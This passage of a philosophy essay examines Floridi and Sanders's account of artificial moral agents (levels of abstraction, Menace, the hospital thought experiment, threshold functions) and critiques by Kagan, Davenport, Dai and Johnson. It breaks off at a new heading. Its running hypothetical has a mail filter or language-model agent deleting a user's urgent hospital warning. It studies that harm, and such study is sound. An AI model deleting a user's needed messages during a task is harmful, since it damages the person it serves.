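Floridi's general answer to worries of this kind is that some levels are better than others. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* says that stating our level allows "pluralism without endorsing relativism", because we can compare and rank levels by how well they serve our purpose, for instance by how informative the resulting model is, how much it explains and whether it fits the data. Floridi (2008) also defended the method in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* as a claim about how we study things, and Floridi and Sanders had already conceded that the rival idea, that reality itself comes in layers, may be untenable.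 They also hold that most things are not agents at any level. Their example is the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall.

Ranking levels rules out some silly choices, such as a level that shows only the colour of the computer when we want to know whether a filter learns. But ranking does not clearly help in the case that matters most. At the level where we see inside Menace's boxes, we see the beads as well as everything we could see during the tournament. We know the exact chance of each move and why that chance has changed. If we rank levels by how much they inform and explain, this level comes first, and at this level Menace is not an agent.

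Floridi could answer that we should prefer the level that suits our purpose, and that an opponent who only wants to know how to play against Menace does not need to count beads. This is reasonable, but it means we need to know our purpose before we can use the test. Lucas's denial that there are natural levels matters less than it first seems to, because Floridi and Sanders regard the levels at which Menace passes the test and those at which it fails as equally natural. We need an argument that a particular level is the right one for moral questions.

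Others have tried to use several levels together. Demir describes how Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller first distinguished the user's view of a program from the designer's, and then added a level for society as a whole, since artificial agents also affect people who don't use them. On this approach, we can still ask the designer how the filter works even though it is an agent from the woman's point of view.

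Another objection is that something can meet all three conditions at an ordinary level and still not be an agent. *From AI to Octopi and Back*, a paper on whether existing AI systems are agents, argues that an octopus's tentacles meet the conditions but that we cannot attribute agency to them, because of how we have to interpret what they do. A tentacle senses its surroundings, moves and adjusts, but when it pulls in a crab we would normally say that the octopus has caught the crab. Floridi and Sanders could accept that a tentacle is an agent in their sense, since they already count companies as agents although companies are made up of people. But they would then be using the word for parts of agents as well as for whole ones, and we could no longer tell from it whether the part or the whole had acted.

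### A language model whose weights do not change

We can use Menace to see what the test implies about language models. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, given the text so far, which is called its *context*. It then picks one, adds it to the context and starts again. Its weights, the numbers set in training, usually stay the same while people use it.

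Suppose the woman finds the deleted warning and tells her language-model agent never to delete anything from the hospital. For the rest of the session, it keeps all of the hospital's messages. If we can see only her instructions and what happens to her mail, the agent is adaptable, because an interaction has changed how it sorts mail. If we can also see the weights and the context, it isn't adaptable, because the same calculation produces every word and her instruction is just more text for it to process. Her instruction has the same role as the beads in Menace.

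Menace plays by the same odds throughout a game and changes only between games, whereas a language model with fixed weights can adapt within a session. If nothing from the session is saved, the next one begins without the woman's instruction, and the agent may delete the hospital's messages again. An observer who saw only the first message of many such sessions would find no adaptability. If the agent can save notes for later sessions, it can adapt across sessions too.

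The agent is also autonomous when we observe it as the woman does. After a single request to clear out routine notices, it may open, classify and delete dozens of messages while she does nothing. At a more detailed level, each step responds to the context the previous step produced. But on the most natural description of what she sees, the agent meets all three conditions, so it is an agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense.

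The objection that the language model has not really changed its rules, because it is only following a new instruction in the same old way, also applies to the secretary. If the woman told him to keep the hospital's messages, he would remember what she said, and his general way of following instructions would probably stay the same. We would still say that he had learned something. If remembering an instruction is enough for him, we need a reason why storing one in a context is not enough for the model.

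A company may use past conversations to train a new version of a model, which does change its weights. This may not make the model adaptable, because engineers decide what to train it on and when. But someone also has to move Menace's beads by hand, and Floridi and Sanders count the result as Menace learning. They could say that Menace's operator only follows the manual, whereas engineers use their own judgement, but their definition of adaptability does not mention this difference.

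### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has more recently applied a similar idea to ChatGPT and other generative models. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he claims that we have separated the ability to act from the need "to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything" (quoted by the philosopher van Lier, who disagrees with him). His 2025 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* adds what its title calls the multiple realisability of agency thesis, roughly the idea that very different kinds of thing can have agency. Moritz College of Law's announcement of a talk by Floridi, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, concludes that we should stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask instead what kind of agents these systems are and what their presence requires of us.

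Menace illustrates the claim. After enough games it plays noughts and crosses without losing, but nobody would say that a stack of matchboxes understands the game. Public Seminar's (2025) introduction to a conversation with Floridi similarly remarks that solving a puzzle is not the same as understanding it.

But the method of abstraction makes one part of the claim harder to defend. Floridi and Sanders said that there is no absolute definition of intelligence and that, like agency, it depends on the level of abstraction. Someone who judges intelligence by conversation, as Turing proposed, may well decide that a current language model has some. Floridi therefore seems to use one level for agency, where only outward changes of state and rule count, and a stricter one for intelligence, where understanding counts too. He may have good reasons for this, since we often want to know what a thing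 will do before we know whether it understands, and most people do mean more by "intelligent" than performing well. But most people also mean more by "agent" than Floridi does, so he still needs to explain why he follows ordinary usage for one word but not the other.

### Looking for agency inside the system

One way to avoid these problems would be to base agency on how a system works, regardless of who is observing it. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They object that agency is not an objective feature of a system if it depends on an observer's frame of reference. They also think outward behaviour can mislead us about what is happening inside. On their reading, Floridi's 2025 paper implies that a sufficiently complex thermostat is an agent, which most people would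 not accept.

Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes by what they do to the information they receive:

- **Class I** systems react without memory. Apart from random noise, their output is just the input scaled up or down, so that if we knew how the system worked we could recover the input from the output. An on/off thermostat is an example.
- **Class II** systems have internal states, so their output can depend on past inputs, but they always transform their input in the same way.
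- **Class III** systems also change the way they transform their input, as a result of what they have done before.

For Class III the idea can be written as two equations:

$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

Here $I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ is the response, $T_t$ is the way the system transforms its input, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. In the second equation, the next transformation depends on the current one and on the response the system has just given. Class II has no second equation because $T$ never changes.

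They suggest that people with blindsight may show Class II processing. These people have damage to the visual cortex. They can respond to things they are not aware of seeing, but they report no sense of agency over those responses.

To show how we might tell the classes apart, Kagan and colleagues simulated three devices: a simple thermostat switch, an ideal memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages and currents it has already received), and a memristor with added mechanisms that slowly adjusted its sensitivity according to its recent activity. They fed each device a signal and compared the input with the output. The thermostat responded immediately and always in the same proportion. The ideal memristor responded after a slight delay and was affected by earlier inputs, but its response settled into a repeating loop. The adaptive memristor's loop drifted,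 and its delay grew over time. The measurements differed between the devices, but Kagan and colleagues say they are not trying to quantify adaptivity precisely.

The hierarchy probably does not escape the problem we found with Menace, however. The adaptive memristor changes its sensitivity according to fixed equations. If we count its sensitivity as part of its internal state, the device has a changing state and an unchanging rule, which is how Kagan and colleagues describe Class II. They put it in Class III because they treat its sensitivity as part of the transformation. The drifting loop does not settle the matter, since a Class II system whose state changed slowly enough would drift too. We still have to choose what to call a state and what to call a rule, as we did with Menace's beads.

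The same choice affects language models, which the paper does not classify. If only the weights count as the transformation, a model with fixed weights is in Class II. If the context counts too, the model fits the equations for Class III, because each word it produces changes how it will respond next. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries an internal state from one step to the next, as examples of Class III. These networks also often have fixed weights when in use, which suggests that a language model could belong in Class III.

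Even if it does, Kagan and colleagues would not conclude that it is an agent, because they offer Class III only as a necessary condition for agency. They also deny that agency of this minimal kind gives a system moral status. Floridi and Sanders make a stronger claim. For them, anything that meets their three conditions at an appropriate level is an agent, and whether it is a moral agent depends only on whether it can cause moral good or evil.

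## The argument that an agent which causes good or harm is a moral agent

Floridi and Sanders call an action *morally qualifiable* if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they call an agent a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action. By their definition, an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable at the chosen level of abstraction. An earthquake can do harm, but it does not learn from experience, so it is not a moral agent.

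Among the mail handlers, the learning filter counts as a moral agent because it is an agent from the woman's point of view and can delete a message that she needs. It need not have understood the warning. The principle also covers good effects, so a filter that keeps a fraudulent email away from her is a moral agent for the same reason.

Floridi and Sanders present this as a moderate criterion because it does not say how to judge what a moral agent does. People can judge the agent's acts by their outcomes or by the intentions behind them. But someone who judges by intentions will find none behind the filter's deletion, so she may well deny that it was the kind of act that can be right or wrong.

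The filter clearly does not meet stricter definitions of moral agency, such as Semler's and the similar one in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Floridi and Sanders therefore need a reason to prefer their definition, and they offer one through a story about a hospital.

### What "moral" adds

The phrase "moral good or evil" raises a difficulty. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders call an action evil if it severely and unnecessarily damages, or can damage, the welfare of its patient, meaning whatever the action affects. They prefer "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a victim with a nervous system. On this definition an earthquake also does evil, though it is natural evil.

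Traditionally, moral evil also requires that the agent be responsible, and so have enough information, freedom and intention. If the principle used "moral evil" in this sense, no mindless program could cause any. So "moral evil" must mean something close to damage here, and the filter differs from the earthquake only in passing the three tests for agents.

The principle then adds very little to those tests. Floridi and Sanders say that even Menace, the matchbox machine, could be "morally charged" with a little contrivance. In their example, a company sells a computer game that uses Menace as the opponent. If Menace still loses after it has had time to learn, players will win too easily and the game may fail in the market, so Menace behaves unethically by losing.

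But if Menace was already a moral agent before anyone sold the game, because someone could have put it to such a use, then nearly every agent is a moral agent, since we can connect almost anything that learns to something people care about. If it was not, it became a moral agent when the company released the game, although its beads had not changed.

### A killer and a healer

In the hospital story, we watch a room through a security camera and can observe how far the figures in it interact, act without prompting and learn. Two of them, H and W, respond to a patient in a bed by recording facts about her health. Both decide for themselves when to change the temperature of the room, and both revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but our description leaves out which is which. Floridi and Sanders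 say that if we cannot tell the difference, we will agree that some artificial agents are moral agents.

We can set out the argument like this:

1. H and W are both agents, and each has done something morally good or evil.
2. One of them is human, and the human is a moral agent.
3. Nothing in our description shows which one is human.
4. Therefore the artificial one is a moral agent too.

The conclusion does not follow unless the description includes everything that matters to being a moral agent. For example, a glass of water and a glass of vodka can look the same in a photograph. The photograph is accurate, but it leaves out the smell and the alcohol, so we cannot conclude from it that both are safe to give to a child.

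Floridi and Sanders do place one constraint on the description, which is that human beings, as the standard moral agents, must qualify under it. But humans would also qualify under a description that recorded only whether something has weight. Floridi and Sanders themselves reject a description under which people qualify as agents, one that records only whether a thing affects its surroundings. That description doesn't distinguish a person from an earthquake, which can hardly count as an agent, so they conclude that it leaves out too much.

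A critic can reason in the same way. A spam filter can hardly count as a moral agent, so a description that makes it one also leaves out too much. Floridi and Sanders would say that this assumes what the critic has to prove. Their reply has some force, because people are more certain that earthquakes are not agents than that learning machines are not. But Floridi and Sanders did not prove their claim about earthquakes either. If a judgement about a particular case can count against one description, such a judgement can count at least a little against another. The critic would do best to name the missing feature, and Floridi and Sanders consider goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility as candidates.

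They also defend leaving out what goes on inside H and W, arguing that we have no direct access to anyone else's mental states and can avoid speculating about them by describing only what we observe. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, reply that something can be hard to know about and still matter. We can't directly feel another person's pain, yet it is central to how we judge what someone did to them.

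This seems right, and we know more about other minds than the defence suggests. Suppose H is the human. An inquest would investigate whether H confused two drugs or stood to inherit the patient's money, and could look for evidence in H's messages, in earlier threats, and in what H did when the patient began to get worse. The camera happens not to show these things. Floridi and Sanders would say that they bear only on whether H is responsible, not on whether H is a moral agent, but the story does not show this, because it starts from a description that leaves out motives.

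*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* disqualifies a system that runs on an unmodifiable table of instructions. Such a table would also let the system's designer tell it from a human, but H and W both revise their procedures, so neither runs on one. Even if a designer could always tell a machine from a person, that would not settle whether the machine is a moral agent. We can tell left-handed people from right-handed people, and both are moral agents. Floridi and Sanders need to show that their description leaves out nothing relevant, and their critics need to show that the differences they find are relevant.

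### Adding goals to the description

One objection is that artificial agents have no goals. Floridi and Sanders reply that we can easily add goals to the description, because programs often behave in a goal-directed way and can even improve how they do so. Suppose W is the artificial figure and is trying to bring the patient's temperature back to 37°C. It warms the room, and when that fails it fetches a blanket. On camera, this persistence would look much the same in a nurse. Both H and W could pass a test for goals, and we still would not know which was human.

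Floridi and Sanders leave goals out because they want to discuss harms that arise from groups and organisations, where considering goals may hinder the discussion. For example, thousands of savers may withdraw their money on the same day and bring down a bank that none of them wanted to harm. This is a good reason to leave goals out when studying such cases, but it does not show that goals are irrelevant to whether an individual is a moral agent.

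Their reply works against anyone who thinks that having a goal just means behaving in a certain way. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri think that this is not enough. An AI system that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients may make decisions with serious consequences and adapt to new conditions, but in their view it only behaves, and does not act, because it has no grasp of justice or harm. They weaken their case by adding that such a system follows predetermined algorithms, since Floridi and Sanders stipulate that H and W do not simply follow predetermined instructions. But their main worry does not depend on this claim, because W could steadily pursue 37°C even if it made no difference to W whether the patient lived. It is a further question whether a moral agent needs purposes that are its own in some stronger sense, or must mean to do what it does. Floridi and Sanders dismiss the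 second requirement, calling intentional states "a nice but unnecessary condition".

### Could it have done otherwise?

We usually excuse people who had no alternative, so a critic might say that artificial agents cannot be moral agents because they are not free. Floridi and Sanders reply that artificial agents are free in two ways. They are non-deterministic, which means that their present state does not fix what they will do next. They also pass what Floridi and Sanders regard as the usual practical test of freedom: they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and they could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptable. Floridi and Sanders think this is enough for their purposes and lets them avoid the old debate about whether the past determines everything we do.

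The appeal to non-determinism is weak. A process may look random only because our description leaves out what determines it, as captures in a chess game may when we can see only the columns. Looking random in this way does not make a process free.

Real randomness does not help either. Imagine a program that deletes each message with a probability of 2%, whatever the message says, and one day deletes the hospital's warning. It could have done otherwise, since it had a 98% chance of keeping the message. A secretary who hates the woman might have been almost certain to delete it. If freedom depended on how likely we were to do something else, the program would be much freer than the secretary.

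An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes two aspects of free will, the freedom to do otherwise and the power of self-determination. The random program is free to do otherwise in a sense, but it lacks self-determination because nothing about the program determines which messages disappear.

Floridi and Sanders would not call this program an agent, since it does not respond to the messages and never learns. Their argument therefore depends on their practical test, which we can try on the learning filter. Suppose the filter scores each message from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles junk, and deletes anything above 90. The hospital's warning scores 94. The filter would have kept the message if it had "chosen" differently, which can only mean if the score had been 90 or lower. But the same is true of a coin-sorting machine, which would have dropped a coin into a different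 slot if the coin had weighed less.

The secretary would also have kept the message if he had chosen to. But he might have chosen differently because he noticed who had sent it, remembered that the woman had just had an operation, or wondered whether she had really meant him to delete things like this. So "could have chosen otherwise" means that the filter could have produced a different score, but that the secretary could have made a different judgement about what to do.

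A defender of Floridi and Sanders may ask whether a judgement is anything more than a very complicated process in the brain. If the past determines everything, the secretary too would have chosen differently only if something earlier had been different. Many philosophers accept this and still think people are free, because people's decisions depend on their reasons. On this view, the secretary differs from the filter in the kind of consideration that could have changed his mind. If the email had said "Open this or you may die", he would probably have read it carefully, whereas the filter might have given it a higher score, since such warnings are common in junk mail.

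Language models make this comparison harder. If the woman had mentioned her operation, her language-model agent might well have kept the warning, and in that respect it resembles the secretary. However, a model's behavior is also partly random, and this randomness is easy to mistake for choice. Suppose that when the agent reads the warning, the model gives a 90% probability to deleting it and a 10% probability to keeping it. In 1,000 identical runs, the agent would keep the warning about 100 times. If engineers set the model to always take the most probable option, the agent would delete it every time. It would be strange to say that changing this setting had removed the agent's freedom.

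Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, draws this conclusion and argues that random variation in a model's output does not amount to choice or authorship. He also argues that a model's outputs are not guided by reasons, and that probabilistic mappings learned from data fully describe how it works. The first point is convincing, but the second needs more support. If scientists gave a complete physical account of the brain, few of us would conclude that nobody had ever acted for a reason. A complete description at one level does not by itself show that a description in terms of reasons is false.

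Some writers attribute more to Floridi and Sanders than they claim. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), which extends their framework to language models, includes responding to reasons and deciding on ethical grounds among the conditions for moral agency, and describes Floridi as attributing moral responsibility to unconscious systems. But Floridi and Sanders's three tests don't require an agent to respond to reasons, and in his 2014 chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi holds that artificial agents can be moral agents without being responsible.

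### Good and evil as a number

Floridi and Sanders suggest that once we have identified a moral agent, we can sometimes calculate whether it is good or evil. A *threshold function* takes the values of all the observables at the chosen level and returns another value. The agent is morally good if this value never exceeds the *tolerance*, a limit that people agree on in advance.

For a mail filter, the function could be the percentage of messages that it wrongly deletes or wrongly lets through. If the tolerance is 2%, a filter that handles 1,000 messages may make up to 20 errors, so it is good if it makes 15 and evil if it makes 25. It is good even if one of the 15 errors was deleting the hospital's warning, and evil even if all 25 were advertisements that it let through.

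This is a fault in the function we chose, not in the idea of using one. We could instead count one point for each ordinary error and 1,000 points for deleting a medical warning, and set the tolerance at 50 points. The verdicts then change places:

| Filter | Errors | By percentage, 2% tolerance | By percentage, 3% tolerance | By points, 50-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 advertisements let through, 1 medical warning deleted | 1.5%: good | 1.5%: good | 1,014: evil |
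| B | 25 advertisements let through | 2.5%: evil | 2.5%: good | 25: good |

Floridi and Sanders took a stricter view of mistakes in their earlier work on measuring evil in computer systems, where they held that one bad instance is enough to judge an action evil, while a good action must be good in every instance. The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* likewise calls an agent evil if some action of its violates the threshold. By this standard, a filter that made a single mistake would be evil. Floridi and Sanders thought it more realistic to allow a fixed percentage of mistakes for a filter that keeps learning.

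Percentages are also a problem, because the error rate must never exceed the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 2% and we count from the first message. If the filter makes its first error on the 40th message, its error rate is 2.5% and it is already evil. To stay within the tolerance, it must make no errors before the 50th message, which is difficult for a program that starts with no information about its user. We can avoid this by counting only the most recent 1,000 messages, or by allowing a learning period, as Floridi and Sanders do for Menace.

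### Who sets the threshold?

The table shows how much a filter's classification depends on the people who choose the function and the tolerance. Filter B becomes good when we raise the tolerance from 2% to 3%, although it has done nothing differently. Floridi and Sanders accept that people must use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. People must also decide what counts as an error and how much worse one error is than another. The filter makes none of these decisions. Fabio Fossa similarly notes in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that the good-or-evil principle applies regardless of who decides what is good or evil.

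This does not by itself disqualify the filter, because we also judge people by standards that others have set. A hospital may investigate a surgeon if too many of her patients die. But she can try to meet the hospital's standard, explain that she takes the most difficult cases, or argue that the standard is bad. If someone adjusts the filter so that it makes fewer errors, it meets its standard without having any view about that standard.

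Floridi and Sanders compare their approach to chess, where a single rating system can cover both people and programs. The comparison is good, but a chess rating only estimates how well a player is likely to do. It does not measure whether the player understands the game or wants to win, and it does not need to for that purpose.

The measure also applies to things that are not agents. Suppose rain gets into a postbox and ruins 25 of its 1,000 letters, including a printed copy of the hospital's warning. The error rate is 2.5%, the same as filter B's. But a postbox fails two of the three tests for agents, so Floridi and Sanders would not call it evil.

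They can reply that the threshold is only for evaluating agents, and that the three tests determine what is an agent. They can also point out that we can repair the postbox and forget about it, but a learning filter that passes in January may fail in June, so someone has to keep checking it. This is a good reason to monitor learning systems more closely than postboxes, but it does not explain why a failure by the filter is evil and a failure by the postbox is a defect. The measure shows how well something does by a standard we care about, whether or not it is an agent. Brey proposes the term "moral factor" for things that have moral effects without being moral agents, which would fit both the filter and the postbox.

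### Is it a moral agent, or a moral agent at a level?

The conclusion that some artificial agents are moral agents can also mislead if we forget the level of abstraction. Johnson and Miller's *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008) criticised Floridi and Sanders on this point. According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, it argued that morality already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts and standards, so we can't widen the class of moral agents simply by moving to a different level.

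Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that even if a system is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at some level, and so counts as a moral agent at that level, Floridi cannot infer that it really is a moral agent. Traffic planners may find it useful to describe a self-driving car as making decisions, but the description does not give the car a mind.

This criticism is not quite fair to Floridi. He says that we can identify an agent only at some level of abstraction, so he would reject the idea of what a thing "really" is apart from any level, and he never claims that describing the car differently gives it a mind. But the criticism does apply to how he and Sanders use their result. They say that the class of moral agents must include artificial agents, and they treat this as a discovery that should change ethics. If they have shown only that a program passes their tests at a level that leaves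 out its code, a critic can agree with them without changing any ethical views.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also consider that a defender of Floridi might accuse critics of clinging to the idea he wants to replace, that only beings with a psychology like ours can take part in morality. They answer that the connection between moral agency and the mind comes from the standard account of action, on which only a being with mental states can act, and not from a prejudice in favour of humans. But Floridi could propose a different concept of action, so this answer will not persuade him unless we would lose something important by adopting his concept.

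They think we would lose the distinction between having a moral role and being a moral agent. A device that reminds drivers to fasten their seat belts has a moral role, and so does an algorithm that keeps race and religion out of loan decisions. We can study, improve and criticise such systems because of their effects on people without calling them moral agents. This seems to me the most useful part of their critique, because it preserves most of what Floridi wanted. We can still evaluate and correct anything that has a moral role, even when no human is clearly to blame.

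### Davenport's stronger claim

H and W are alike only in what a camera and three tests can detect. Davenport's *Moral Mechanisms* (2014) relies on a much closer likeness. He accepts *computationalism*, the view that thinking, including human thinking, is fundamentally computation. On his version, a mind is a system that builds models of its surroundings, uses them to predict the results of different actions, and selects the action most likely to achieve its goals. Whether a system is a mind depends on how its states cause one another, not on what it is made of, so the same organisation could exist in brain cells or in silicon.

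Davenport argues that either something that is not human can be a moral agent, or human biology has a special ingredient that nothing else has, in which case computationalism is false. He looks for such an ingredient and does not find one. He thinks morality is about how members of a group should treat one another so that the group and its members do well, and that this does not depend on what the members are made of.

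Feelings are the most obvious candidate for such an ingredient. Davenport thinks that emotions are shortcuts that often lead us to behave badly, so agents without them might even be better members of society. He takes pain more seriously, because the few people born unable to feel it often break bones without noticing and survive to adulthood only because their families watch over them. He concludes that any sophisticated agent would need something that does the job of pain, but that it need not be biological. He admits that computationalism has no ready explanation of why pain feels like anything, though he doubts that this matters for moral behaviour.

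Davenport also responds to the objection that a programmed machine is never responsible because its programmer is. He distinguishes the machine's hardware, its ability to learn, and the rules it learns from experience. The manufacturer is responsible for the hardware and the ability to learn, much as a baby gets its body and its ability to learn from its parents' DNA. But no manufacturer can foresee what the machine will learn later. If a programmer types in the rules, the programmer is responsible. If the machine learns them from experience, Davenport says, there is nobody to blame but the machine, just as we hold adults responsible although parents, schools and religions have shaped them. He considers it debatable whether people have free will, but if they do, and if computationalism is true, he sees no reason why machines could not have it too.

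Davenport's argument avoids the problem with the hospital story. The camera leaves out almost everything that happens inside H and W, so a critic can easily suspect that it omits something important. If a machine had the same organisation as a person, down to how each state leads to the next, the critic would have to say what else could matter and defend that answer. The critic might, for example, appeal to consciousness.

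Floridi and Sanders require a moral agent to be adaptable, but Davenport thinks a machine might get by without learning if everything it needed to know were built in and its moral surroundings stayed the same. This casts doubt on adaptability as a condition for moral agency. An injury might leave the secretary unable to learn anything new but still able to think clearly about what was in front of him. If he then read the warning, understood it and deleted it out of spite, he would have done wrong, even if he could never change his ways.

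Davenport's claim is stronger, but it applies to far fewer machines. By "robot" he means a machine with mental abilities more or less equal to ours, so his argument does not cover the learning filter. It also does not show that current language models are moral agents, since it requires the same organisation as ours and not just similar results. Menace and a careful human player may both never lose at noughts and crosses, but the matchboxes work nothing like the person.

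Later in the paper, Davenport seems to make a weaker claim. He says that a moral agent takes into account how its actions will affect others, and that we could be sure something does this only by looking at its inner workings. Since we usually can't do that, he thinks we should give dogs, robots and aliens the benefit of the doubt, as we do with other people. But we have good reason to give it to other people. They have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, so they probably consider others in roughly the way we do. We don't have this evidence for most machines, and for some, such as the filter with a fixed rule, we can read the code and see that they don't consider others.

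## Whether a moral agent needs purposes of its own

In the hospital story, the artificial figure W tries as persistently as a nurse to bring the patient's temperature back to 37°C. But a nurse usually wants the patient to get better, whereas W may only be working towards a number somebody entered. Many critics of Floridi and Sanders think this is why W is not a moral agent. They hold that a moral agent needs purposes of its own, but they disagree about what makes a purpose one's own.

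### Mechanistic and volitional agency

*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) contrasts two views of agency. On the *mechanistic* view, an agent is something that can take in information and act on it. On the *volitional* view, an agent decides according to its own desires, including desires about what kind of person to become. Dai thinks AI researchers often assume the mechanistic view without saying so, for instance when they give a language model moral dilemmas that psychologists wrote for people and compare its answers with people's.

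Her main example of the mechanistic view is a definition by Christian List and Philip Pettit, who wanted to know whether organised groups can be agents. On their definition, an agent has three features:

- It has representational states, which depict how things are around it.
- It has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be.
- It can process these states so that it steps in when the world does not match what it requires.

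List and Pettit use a simple robot as an example of an agent. Dai describes a robot arm told to move a bowl to the sink. Its camera image and its model's weights represent where things are, the instruction is its motivational state, and it intervenes by picking up the bowl. A language model fits the definition almost as easily. Its weights and the values it computes from the current text are its representations, the user's prompt and the developers' fine-tuning supply its motivational states, and it acts by generating text.

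A thermostat seems to fit List and Pettit's definition of an agent. It registers that the room is at 18°C, its dial is set to 20°C, and it switches on the boiler. Floridi and Sanders would exclude the thermostat because it never changes its own rules, but unlike List and Pettit, they do not require an agent to have goals. Neither definition depends on whether the agent cares about its goals or where it got them. List and Pettit do, however, add further conditions for holding an agent responsible for what it does.

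### Taylor on evaluation and original purpose

Dai takes the volitional view from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who distinguished two ways of evaluating our options. In *weak evaluation*, we compare only their results. In *strong evaluation*, we also compare the motives behind them and ask what sort of person each would make us. Suppose the secretary has a long email left to read at the end of the day. He evaluates weakly if he considers only whether deleting it would get him home sooner and whether anyone would notice. He evaluates strongly if he decides to read it because deleting it would be careless and he doesn't want to be a careless person.

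For Taylor, strong evaluation defines human agency. Animals make complicated decisions, but they do not ask which option would make them better animals. Dai illustrates the difference with driving. Someone who knows every rule of the road and handles a car skilfully is not yet a good driver, because she must also keep choosing to drive well.

Requiring strong evaluation for every moral act would be too demanding. Someone who jumps into a pond to save a child may not think about his character, and we admire him no less for that. The requirement is more plausible if a moral agent only needs to be capable of strong evaluation.

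Taylor also distinguished original purposes from derivative ones. He held that things matter to agents, which have purposes in a "strong, original sense". A computer that calculates a company's payroll has only a *derivative* purpose, because it is calculating the payroll only in relation to the people who designed it and use it for that. If somebody ran the same program tomorrow to calculate pi, the machine would be calculating pi.

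Taylor says that animals, like people, have original purposes. A dog wants its dinner whether or not anyone has a use for the dog. But dogs do not evaluate strongly, so on the volitional view original purposes cannot be enough for moral agency. They are at most one of the things a moral agent needs.

Dai considers whether an AI system might do something like strong evaluation. In a training method called Constitutional AI, developers write principles, a model judges which of its possible answers fit them better, and training makes the better-fitting answers more likely. We could describe this as asking which version of the model would be morally better. Dai replies that the purpose is still derivative, because people wrote the principles. She could also have said that the model only compares answers. The developers' procedure turns those comparisons into a new version of the model, and it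 does not require the model to have any view about what to become.

Her other arguments are weaker. She argues that because producing an answer does not change a model's weights, its decisions do not change what it is. But what a language-model agent writes can change how it acts for the rest of a session, or longer if it keeps notes. She also says the weights contain only representations of the world and no sense of self, but she does not show this. Later she accepts that nobody can verify whether strong evaluation is taking place in a machine.

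The payroll example also fails to distinguish two ways in which a purpose can be derivative. A purpose may exist only in how other people describe a machine, or other people may have given the machine a purpose that it then really has. The payroll computer's purpose is of the first kind, since we can change it without touching the computer. But if developers train a language model to refuse to write threatening letters, it will refuse no matter who uses it or what they think it is for. The developers gave the model this disposition, but it no longer depends on them and would persist even if the company closed and everyone who had trained the model died.

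### Can we leave intentions until later?

A related objection is that nothing can be a moral agent unless it has intentions. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders answer it the same way they defended their description of H and W, by arguing that we have no reliable access to mental states and that intentions matter only later, when we ask whether an agent is responsible.

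Dai agrees that we cannot check for original purposes. Floridi and Sanders respond by dropping the requirement, whereas Dai stops asking whether AI is an agent and studies the people and political processes that produce it. We therefore cannot tell which of them is right just from our lack of access to an agent's inner states. We also need to know whether purposes matter to moral agency.

Floridi and Sanders claim that intentions matter only for responsibility. This assumes that we can say what an agent did without mentioning its intentions, but for some wrongs we cannot. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker means to deceive, and someone who reveals a friend's secret in her sleep has not betrayed him. The secretary has tried to harm the woman if he deletes the warning because he wants her to stay ill, but not if he deletes it by mistake. His intention therefore affects what he did,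 as well as how responsible he is for it.

Floridi and Sanders could correctly answer that both acts caused the same harm, and that their definition requires nothing more. But their definition also allows something to be a moral agent even if it could never lie, betray anyone or be cruel, and these are among the clearest examples of acting wrongly.

### Moral entities that are not moral agents

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers belong to morality but are not moral agents by themselves. Brey counts Deborah Johnson among the philosophers who extend moral agency to all artefacts, but here she is more cautious. She starts from the conditions that contemporary theories of action typically set:

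1. There is an agent with an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The internal state causes this outward event.
4. The event has an outward effect.
5. The effect is on a patient, which it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks that computers easily meet every condition except the one about mental states. In the mail story, changes inside the learning filter cause it to remove a message, which harms the woman. But Johnson denies that computers have mental states. Even if we could describe them as having some, she says, they would not have intendings to act, because these arise from an agent's freedom.

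She still thinks a computer differs morally from a rock. A rock rolls down a hill from necessity, and a computer in use also behaves from necessity, but people made the computer with something in mind. She says that computers therefore have intentionality, meaning that they are directed at something, and that this directedness is connected to the intentions of their makers and users. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the computer and the user all contribute, and we should evaluate all three. For the learning filter, this means looking at how its designers let it learn, what it learned, and how the woman marked her messages and relied on the result.

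This also gives Johnson a reply to Floridi and Sanders. She argues that levels of abstraction that separate a computer from its designers and users are irrelevant to whether it is a moral agent. The method of abstraction needs claims of this kind, but her reason for this one would apply to people too. She says that even future computers, however independently they behave, will be direct or indirect products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. The secretary is also such a product, because his parents decided to have him and his schools taught him to read, yet we can ask whether he is a moral agent without including his parents in the description.

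Johnson therefore needs her claim about freedom. She says that human beings can reason about how to behave and then choose, whereas computers behave from necessity. But people may behave from necessity too, if the past determines everything, so we would have to know what feature of human reasoning makes it free and whether a machine could have that feature.

### Rules that come from other people

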